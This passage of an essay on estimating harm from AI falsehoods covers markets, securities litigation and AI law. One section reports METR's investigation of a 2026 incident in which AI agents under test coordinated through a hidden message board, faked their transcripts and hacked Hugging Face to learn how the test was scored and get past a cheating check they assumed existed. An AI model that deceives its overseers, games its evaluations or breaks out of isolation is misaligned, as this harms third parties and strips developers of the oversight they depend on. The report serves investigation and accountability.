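These markets have a fairly good record of forecasting. In 2008 Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken and is not a forecast. Once they adjusted the polls for the way early leads usually fade, the polls were more accurate than the market.

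The objection matters more than the forecasting record for measuring harm, because the aim is to find out how many people the video fooled. Suppose the candidate leads by 1 point and forecasts of the final lead have a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives a 63% chance of winning. If the video cuts the lead by half a point, that chance falls to 57%, and the contract's price falls by about 6 cents. If the lead had been 9 points, the same loss of support would have lowered the price by only a tenth of a cent.

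Many contracts also trade rarely. If the best offer to buy is 58 cents and the best offer to sell is 62, the recorded price can jump by 4 cents just because a buyer follows a seller. Thin markets are also cheap to manipulate. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that one trader supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on the Intrade exchange in the last two weeks of the 2012 campaign, and lost millions of dollars. The trader may have wanted to make Romney look stronger than he was, but the trades would look the same if the trader sincerely expected him to win.

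A trader who knows the video is fake may still sell the contract because they expect others to panic, then buy it back at a lower price. This selling would lower the price even if no trader believed the video.

Most beliefs that matter for AI harm have no prediction-market contract. A market can settle a bet on an election, but not one on whether chatbot users think bromide is safe to eat. A contract on whether bromide is safe would attract traders who know the answer, so its price would be a poor measure of what people misled by a chatbot believed.

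### Why share prices leave out most of the harm

The stock market might still contain some information about AI's wider dangers. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tested whether investors earn a higher average return on shares that are sensitive to news about those dangers. Economists call a risk "priced" if investors earn this higher return.

Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025, used software to find recurring topics, and matched the topics to an existing catalogue of seven kinds of risk. Four kinds appeared often enough to give a daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated each share's beta to unexpected changes in each measure, much as researchers use the market model to estimate a share's beta to the market.

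Only misinformation was reliably priced. After standard adjustments, shares with the highest betas to misinformation earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month (about 6% to 7% a year) more than those with the lowest. The result was statistically significant in all 30 versions of the main test, but the versions reuse the same shares and news, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 separate studies would be.

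The "misinformation" label is misleading, however, because the largest peaks in this news came mainly from government policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen concludes that the measure probably tracks how clear AI policy is, and that investors want compensation for holding shares that do badly when policy is uncertain. This explanation fits the data from before ChatGPT, which show the same pattern even though AI-written falsehoods were much rarer then. The study therefore gives no estimate of the cost of false AI output.

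The results for the other risks don't show that those risks are harmless. Investors can protect themselves against a disaster at one company by owning shares in many, so they need no extra return for bearing that risk. But the expected cost of the disaster can lower that company's share price.

A more basic problem is that a share price reflects only what shareholders expect to receive. Harm to anyone else affects the price only if investors expect it to reduce the company's profits through fines, damages, lost customers or stricter rules. Suppose a chatbot does $100 million of harm to its users, and investors expect the company to pay for a tenth of it. Shareholders lose $10 million, which for a company worth $1 trillion is 0.001% of its value, a thousandth of an ordinary 1% daily movement. If the harmful feature also attracts users, as flattery may, the share price could rise.

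### Influence campaigns

Reports on covert influence campaigns usually measure their reach, because that is what companies can observe. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns, devised a six-category "Breakout Scale". It runs from category 1, for campaigns that stay within one community on one platform, to category 6, for campaigns that lead to a policy response or a call for violence. In May 2024 OpenAI applied the scale to five campaigns that had used its models and put none above category 2, the category for content that spreads to other platforms or other communities, but not both.

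An AI company can see what its model wrote, and a platform can see who viewed or shared it, but neither can see whether it changed anyone's mind. Some views come from an influence campaign's own accounts, and many come from people who already agree. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter users' exposure to Russian accounts before the 2016 American election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures and that exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

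AI-generated content can reach a large audience and have little or no effect, while a faked phone call to one employee can empty a company's bank account.

*Counterfactual Neural Temporal Point Process for Estimating Causal Influence of Misinformation* (Zhang, Cao and Liu, 2022) tries to estimate influence directly from social media records. It treats a user's engagement with a false post, such as a like or comment, as the event. A neural network predicts the average features of the user's own posts, such as how positive they are, over a fixed period afterwards, both with and without the engagement. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect on that user.

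The main difficulty is that people engage with what already interests them, and platforms then show them more of it. To reduce this bias, the researchers trained the network to summarise each user's history without revealing whether the user was about to engage with a post. This makes engaged and unengaged users more comparable, roughly as random assignment would. On real data about COVID-19 vaccines, they found that misinformation made people's feelings towards the vaccines more negative.

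The method can adjust only for causes that show up in a user's history. A user whose friend fell ill after a vaccination might both like a false post and write angrily about vaccines, and the method would wrongly attribute the anger to the post. It also measures what people post, not what they believe or whether they get vaccinated. Still, it measures a change in behaviour, unlike a count of views.

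### The break-in at Hugging Face

When an incident leaves unusually complete records, investigators can try to trace its causes directly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

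The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages by creating folders in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

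| Time (UTC, approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task sets up the main message board |
| 9 July, 08:00 | The same agent suggests looking for Hugging Face login details |
| 10 July, 09:40 | Another agent finds working login details on the internet |
| 11 July, 04:40 | That agent finds a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, 16:00 | An agent runs its own code on the servers |
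| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

METR built this sequence from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow an idea from one agent to the next. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

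They also tested whether their transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they judged that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board and included a little over 90% of the activity itself.

At least 96 transcripts were partly false, because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. The investigators also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

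OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and the seventh was added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. METR says that every important removal was mentioned. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms.

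### What the records prove

The records are strong evidence of what the agents did, in what order, and what they wrote about their reasons. They also led to a different explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored.

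Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI had no such check. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find a way past this supposed grader.

This level of detail protects against mistakes that a study of daily totals could easily make. The transcripts show that activity collapsed more than a day before Hugging Face cut off access, when many agents stopped for reasons METR could not establish. A comparison of 11 July with 14 July would attribute most of the decline to the company, because the attack ended around the time it cut off access.

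The records provide weaker evidence about but-for causes. After an agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. The timing and the agents' written reasoning make it very likely that the news led them to participate. But METR's transcripts cover only agents that had used the board. Tens of thousands of others were running at the same time, and comparing them with the board's users would help show how much of the behaviour depended on the board.

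OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block GPT-5.6 Sol from hacking. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different, unreleased model. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted that model and barred its researchers from using it, so an outside team can't rerun the incident with one element changed.

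One incident also can't show how often such incidents happen. METR wants AI companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. If the logs also recorded how many agents ran and under what conditions, researchers would have the baseline of ordinary days that an event study needs.

### What California still has to show

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

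In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had them under control. He is suing under California's laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices.

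A public nuisance is a serious and unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2003), requires that the condition affect a substantial number of people at the same time, that its seriousness outweigh the social value of the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The last requirement is more flexible than a strict but-for test, so if two fires merge and burn down a house, each can count as a substantial factor.

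Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it is harder to establish whether an attack on one company affected the public. Bonta describes similar attacks on other targets, including a foreign government's health database, and says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To interpret that figure, a court would want to know what OpenAI counted as losing control, how many tests it ran, and how many of the incidents affected anyone outside the company.

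METR's timeline gives some support to the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. On 26 June, agents gained full control of the package store, where agents were already leaving messages for one another. On 4 July, their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaw that had given agents control, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, then approved a restart on 7 July. The new message board appeared a day later. It used only the ordinary permissions that agents needed to install software, so fixing the earlier flaw did not prevent it. Bonta can argue that OpenAI knew agents were misusing the store and restarted too soon, though OpenAI can answer that it had repaired the problem it knew about.

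Even a successful nuisance claim covers only the harm that the evidence connects to the defendant. California won a nuisance case against three companies over lead paint in homes, and the trial judge ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (Justia, 2017), an appeal court found insufficient evidence that the companies had caused the problem in homes built after 1950, and ordered the judge to recalculate the fund. In OpenAI's case, a court might similarly find that poor isolation of the agents caused the attack but that another practice Bonta objects to did not.

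The claim about misleading safety statements needs less evidence of causation. When California enforces its law on unfair business practices, it generally has to show only that statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone relied on them or lost money. Investors suing over similar statements would have to prove both.

Bonta's demand for profits raises the disaggregation problem again. METR reports that the main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. To connect the model to any revenue, California would have to show that cheaper or faster testing improved the products OpenAI did sell, and then estimate what those products would have earned if the company had tested more carefully.

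## Estimating total harm and assigning the burden of proof

Investors who prove that a falsehood moved a share price still have to work out what it cost each of them. An event study measures the fall in price on the day of the correction, but damages also depend on how much the falsehood inflated the price on earlier days.

### From a price fall to damages

Kubota and Leopard (2026), in *4th Circ. Boeing Class Cert. Ruling May Have Limited Reach*, describe how experts usually apply the out-of-pocket formula (inflation at purchase minus inflation at sale). The expert measures how far the company's share price fell after a correction, removes the part of the fall due to other news, and applies the rest to the share price on earlier days.

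The last step is the hardest. Suppose a company lies in January. Its shares trade at $100 in March, but an industry slump halves the price by July. In September the truth comes out, with no other news, and the price falls from $50 to $45. Alice buys 100 shares in March and Ben buys 100 in July. Both still hold their shares in October, when the lie no longer inflates the price.

| Assumption about inflation | Per share in March | Per share in July | Alice's damages | Ben's damages |
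|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of dollars every day | $5 | $5 | $500 | $500 |
| Same percentage of the price every day | $10 | $5 | $1,000 | $500 |
| None until the hidden problem arose in June | $0 | $5 | $0 | $500 |

A constant dollar amount suits a hidden debt of fixed size, while a constant percentage suits a lie that affects all future profits proportionally. The September fall is the same in every row, so the expert has to use facts about the business to choose between the two.

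The constant-percentage method can also produce damages where there should be none. If Alice had sold in August at $50, the inflation in her shares would have dropped from $10 to $5, and she would receive $500 under the formula. But the inflation would have dropped because of the slump rather than because the truth came out, so *Dura* should bar her claim.

To estimate total harm, the expert multiplies the inflation in each day's share price by the number of shares that investors bought that day and held until the correction, then adds up the daily figures and adjusts for investors who sold between partial corrections.

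### The Comcast rule

A damages model can be statistically sound and still measure the wrong thing. Troutman Pepper Locke's *From Comcast to Boeing* (2026) explains the leading case, in which cable subscribers accused Comcast of swapping systems with competitors to dominate whole regions and overcharge. The subscribers had four theories of how this raised prices, but the trial judge accepted only one for class treatment. Their expert had compared actual prices with what prices would have been without any of the four mechanisms, so the model did not isolate the effect of the one the judge accepted.

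In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the class should not have been certified, because a damages model has to measure only the harm from the theory still in the case. If the four practices together raised a bill by $10 a month and the one still in the case accounted for $3, the model would overstate the damages Comcast owed by $7 a month.

Judges in securities cases seldom treated this as an obstacle. Roper and colleagues describe one exception, a case against the oil company BP in which a Texas judge wrote in 2014 that investors do not meet their burden "by asking the Court simply to trust them".

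The Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling against FirstEnergy's investors also concerned whether a damages method fit the legal claims. The investors had sued under both the Securities Act of 1933 and the Exchange Act of 1934. As Paul, Weiss' *Sixth Circuit Raises the Bar for Class Certification in Federal Securities Fraud* explains, the Securities Act contains its own damages formula, while the Exchange Act has none and requires proof of loss causation. The trial judge had checked the investors' method against the Securities Act and assumed that it would work for the Exchange Act.

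After the ruling, the same trial judge gave the investors class status again on 30 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FirstEnergy Investors Win Class Status Despite Appellate Setback* (2026). In May, FirstEnergy asked the Sixth Circuit to overturn certification again, as Corso (2026) reported in *FirstEnergy Urges 6th Circ. To Again Nix Investors' Class Cert*.

### Boeing's investors and the menu of options

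After two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Boeing told investors that it was putting safety first and would stop "traveled work", the practice of moving an aircraft down the production line before workers have finished the current stage. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing's shares fell 8% on the next trading day. Investors sued over 75 statements, according to Jones Day's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Securities Fraud Case* (2026).

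The plaintiffs' economist, Chad Coffman, wrote only a few pages on damages. He said he would use the out-of-pocket formula, and that the inflation in the share price might be a constant dollar amount, a constant percentage or something else. The trial judge accepted this. Less than a week later, Coffman filed a report for the next stage of the case that did choose a method, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Litigation, Establishing a High Bar* (2026).

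On 20 July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, reversed the class certification. It held that a "menu of options" is not a method, and that the out-of-pocket formula is only a legal description of damages until somebody explains how to measure the inflation in the share price on a given day. Investors must now commit to a method and show with evidence that it works for the whole class, fits their theory of liability and isn't speculative. Boeing's investors had not settled whether the statements raised the share price or kept it from falling.

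The judges doubted that Coffman's later report would have been enough either. He assumed that the fraud inflated Boeing's share price by the same percentage throughout, reasoning that every statement hid the same shortcuts on safety and quality. A&O Shearman's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification In Securities Class Action* (2026) quotes the court's response that giving each of dozens of varied statements "the exact same effect on the market is speculation".

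Coffman's assumption is partly defensible. If all the statements hid the same fact, the expert needs only one inflation figure per day, however many statements there were. But that figure could easily have differed between 2021 and 2024. The 8% fall also followed both an accident and a revelation. If investors had thought such an accident 5% likely when its true probability was 20%, only about 16% of the fall, or 1.3% of the share price, would have been inflation.

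### How far the Boeing ruling reaches

Lawyers disagree about what the decision changes. Debevoise's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Boeing Requires Securities Plaintiffs to Satisfy the Strict* (2026) calls it a powerful tool for defendants and expects a conflict with the Second Circuit, which in *Waggoner v. Barclays* (2017) did not require investors seeking class certification to present a damages model that accounts for changes in share-price inflation over time.

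Kubota and Leopard, whose firm represents investors, see no conflict. They note that the Boeing judges distinguished *Waggoner*, where the investors had committed to a single theory and relied on one correction. They also argue that asking an expert to separate causes at certification amounts to demanding proof of loss causation, which *Halliburton I* forbids at that stage.

Their best argument is that certification is meant to find out whether investors share the same questions. If a schedule overstates inflation in March, it does so for everyone who bought in March. A flaw in the method would therefore affect the whole class, and one trial can settle whether the flaw exists.

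Still, a judge can't tell whether an unnamed method works for a class. Requiring the expert to name one seems reasonable, and it should cost less than in antitrust cases. FTI Consulting's *Implications of Recent Boeing Decision on 10b-5 Class Certifications* (2026) notes that experts in those cases already present detailed models from much larger sets of data. FTI's economists think the Boeing ruling may be a warning about one weak record. In September the investors asked the Fourth Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Investors Ask 4th Circuit To Reconsider Boeing Class Certification Decision* (Mealey's, 2026).

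### Avandia, a case without a share price

A day after the Boeing ruling, the Third Circuit decided a case closer to AI harm, because no market price connected the false claim to the loss. Judge Ambro's opinion in *In re Avandia* (2026) concerns a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) marketed as good for the heart, though by 2004 the company's own research had begun to suggest the opposite. Health plans sued under a federal racketeering law, arguing that GSK misled doctors into writing more prescriptions, so the plans paid for an expensive drug instead of a cheap one.

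Doctors wrote about 1.2 million Avandia prescriptions a month between 2004 and 2006. After a medical journal published a study of the risk in 2007, monthly prescriptions fell below 500,000 by the end of that year.

One of the plans' experts used a regression to estimate that 41% of prescriptions would not have been written without the fraud. The trial judge excluded the estimate, partly because American carbon emissions had a statistically significant effect on Avandia prescriptions in the same model. Anyone who estimates the effect of a chatbot on, say, poisonings could easily run a similar check by adding an irrelevant series to the model and seeing whether it also appears to cause poisonings.

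A second expert's estimate, of about $1 billion, survived. He assumed that if GSK had published its own findings earlier, prescriptions would have fallen as they did after the 2007 study. He therefore inferred the effect of a falsehood from its correction, as in the securities cases on inflation maintenance. His method has the same weakness, because the fall had several causes, including the FDA's order by the end of 2007 for its strictest kind of warning.

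The trial judge had certified the class largely on GSK's marketing materials and its internal studies, which showed that some campaigns increased prescriptions. GSK objected that the studies did not separate the claims about the heart from the rest of its marketing. The Third Circuit sent the case back because the trial judge had not resolved that objection. Ambro wrote that statistics can prove reliance for a whole class, but only if they establish causation, not just correlation. Reed Smith's *No “participation trophies” in class actions* adds that the court thought the plans' evidence oversimplified how doctors decide what to prescribe.

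The plans did not need to show that every doctor was deceived. If the fraud caused 41% of prescriptions, and prescriptions were independent, a plan that paid for six had a 96% chance of paying for at least one that the fraud caused. Even if the fraud caused only 1%, a plan that paid for 300 had a 95% chance.

The same statistic does much less for one person. A patient who took a single decision after talking to a chatbot would have a 41% chance of having been affected, which falls short of "more likely than not". Suits over AI advice may therefore be easier for insurers, who pay for thousands of injuries, than for the people who suffered them. (No court has considered this, and the comparison is the author's own.)

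### A worked total for AI persuasion

Suppose one million people finish a conversation with a persuasive model. The model raises the share who hold some false view by 3 percentage points, and 40% of that shift lasts. The number of lasting changes of view is

1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000

None of these inputs is known exactly, so a range is more honest.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
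| People exposed | 500,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Shift | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Lasting changes of view | 1,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |

The high figure is 60 times the low one, but the total would reach either one only if all three inputs were wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, the 95% range for the total is about 2,300 to 26,000. The shift contributes most to that uncertainty, so a larger trial would narrow the range more than better figures on exposure or persistence would.

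Definitions can matter more than statistical error. If the million "exposed" people were only invited to chat, and 5% of them finished, the central estimate falls from 12,000 to 600, below the lowest figure in the table. The estimate also assumes that 40% of the effect remains, which is close to what the large 2025 British trials found after a month. With the 14% that remained after five to ten months in the 2026 trials, the total would be 4,200.

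The three points must also measure a change in how many people hold the view. Many trials instead report average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, and that average can rise by three points without anyone changing sides.

The *Comcast* rule would reduce the total further, because a lawsuit over false statements alone can't include harm from the model's true arguments. GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds when researchers told it to use only true arguments. If the same proportion applied here, the lawsuit could cover about 8,000 of the 12,000 changes.

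### Why a change of view is not yet a loss

Dura's investors overpaid without necessarily losing anything, and a person can likewise believe something false for years without being harmed. Suppose the 12,000 people come to believe that a medicine they take is unnecessary. If 5% stop taking it, and stopping adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the expected number of extra deaths is 0.6. If half stop and the added risk is 1 in 50, the expected number is 120, even though the persuasion estimate is the same.

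When content changes people's political views, it is often unclear what the loss would be. Twelve thousand changed votes spread across a large country would probably not change an election result, but in one close constituency they could decide who wins. A voter who changes sides after hearing a misleading argument has arguably been wronged, but that wrong has no market price.

The count of changed views can also miss real losses. If a chatbot persuades someone to act on a belief they already hold, as in the petition experiments, the count does not rise, even if the action is disastrous.

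### The case for presuming harm

The *Basic* presumption exists because thousands of investors could not each prove that they relied on a statement. Chatbot users have a similar difficulty and less evidence. The developer keeps the logs, knows which version of the model answered, and can rerun the conversation with a safeguard switched on or assign safeguards to users at random. A user may have only her memory of the conversation, as in the bromide case.

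If the law presumed harm unless the developer disproved it, the developer, who is best able to run an experiment, would have a reason to run one. Developers would also have less reason to run small trials, because a null result from a study with little statistical power, which can now serve as reassurance, would not rebut the presumption.

In securities litigation, few class actions over false statements could exist without the presumption of reliance from *Basic*. But the presumption has not reliably produced good evidence from defendants. In most of their attempts to disprove price impact up to 2022, they offered no event study of their own. Courts might get more useful evidence from AI developers by ordering specific tests than by relying on a presumption to prompt them to produce it.

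### The case against

The presumption of reliance in *Basic* rests on a market price that carries a statement's effect to every buyer. Private conversations have no equivalent. In the Avandia case, the Third Circuit refused to presume that doctors relied on a claim merely because GSK had made it to all of them.

Coincidence is also a larger problem. Suppose 10 million people a year ask a chatbot about their medicines, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people, would have a serious reaction within the next month anyway. If the chatbot causes 50 more reactions, a presumption based on timing alone would attribute all 1,050 to it, which is 21 times the number it caused.

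Developers might find the presumption almost impossible to rebut. Defendants in securities cases have good data and experienced experts, yet in 2025 they disproved price impact in only three of 11 cases, and only for some statements in those three. An AI developer that could not rebut the presumption might stop its model from answering medical questions, and its users would lose good advice as well as bad.

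These objections count against a presumption that begins as soon as somebody is hurt after using a chatbot. They are weaker if a court first requires the claimant to show that she received the output, that it was false or unsafe, and that her injury is of the kind such advice would produce. The developer would have to hand over its logs and then prove that she would probably have done the same thing without the model. That division seems fair, since each side would prove what it is better placed to know.

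Anyone who claims a total for a whole population should still have to justify it. A developer can't rebut a figure of 12,000 if nobody has explained where the 3 points came from. Boeing succeeded with roughly this argument.

### A safety claim that was probably true but poorly supported

Developers make claims about harm before anyone sues them. Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

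METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

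How to read this review depends on who has the burden of proof. Critics would fail if they had to show that the models are dangerous, because METR thinks the risk is probably low, but METR's judgement of the evidence is a serious problem for Anthropic if the company has to show that they are safe. Putting the burden on the developer seems better for catastrophic risks, where nobody can wait for injuries to supply the missing data. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker as models become more capable, so the developer would have to make its case again for each more capable model.

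### How statutes word causation and harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, covers the risk that an advanced model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

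"Materially contribute" is looser than a but-for test. If two models each gave an attacker enough help, both could count as contributing. But the threshold leaves out harm that accumulates one conversation at a time. If 51 people died after 51 separate conversations about their medicines, the deaths would be hard to treat as a single incident.

Two exclusions in the Act resemble arguments from securities cases. One, much like the truth-on-the-market defence, excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This favours developers, because public information can still be hard for a novice to find. Under the other, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The Act's definition determines what large developers must assess and report, but the Act does not set compensation for victims.

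The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to covering the full chain from AI output to loss. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and lead them to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A persuasion trial with a control group could test whether a technique changes behaviour in this way, provided it measured decisions as well as opinions. The Act sets a lower standard for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, where a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough.

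The EU has also adopted a conditional presumption of causation. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant proves that a product was defective and that her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. But the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a software defect or just incorrect information.
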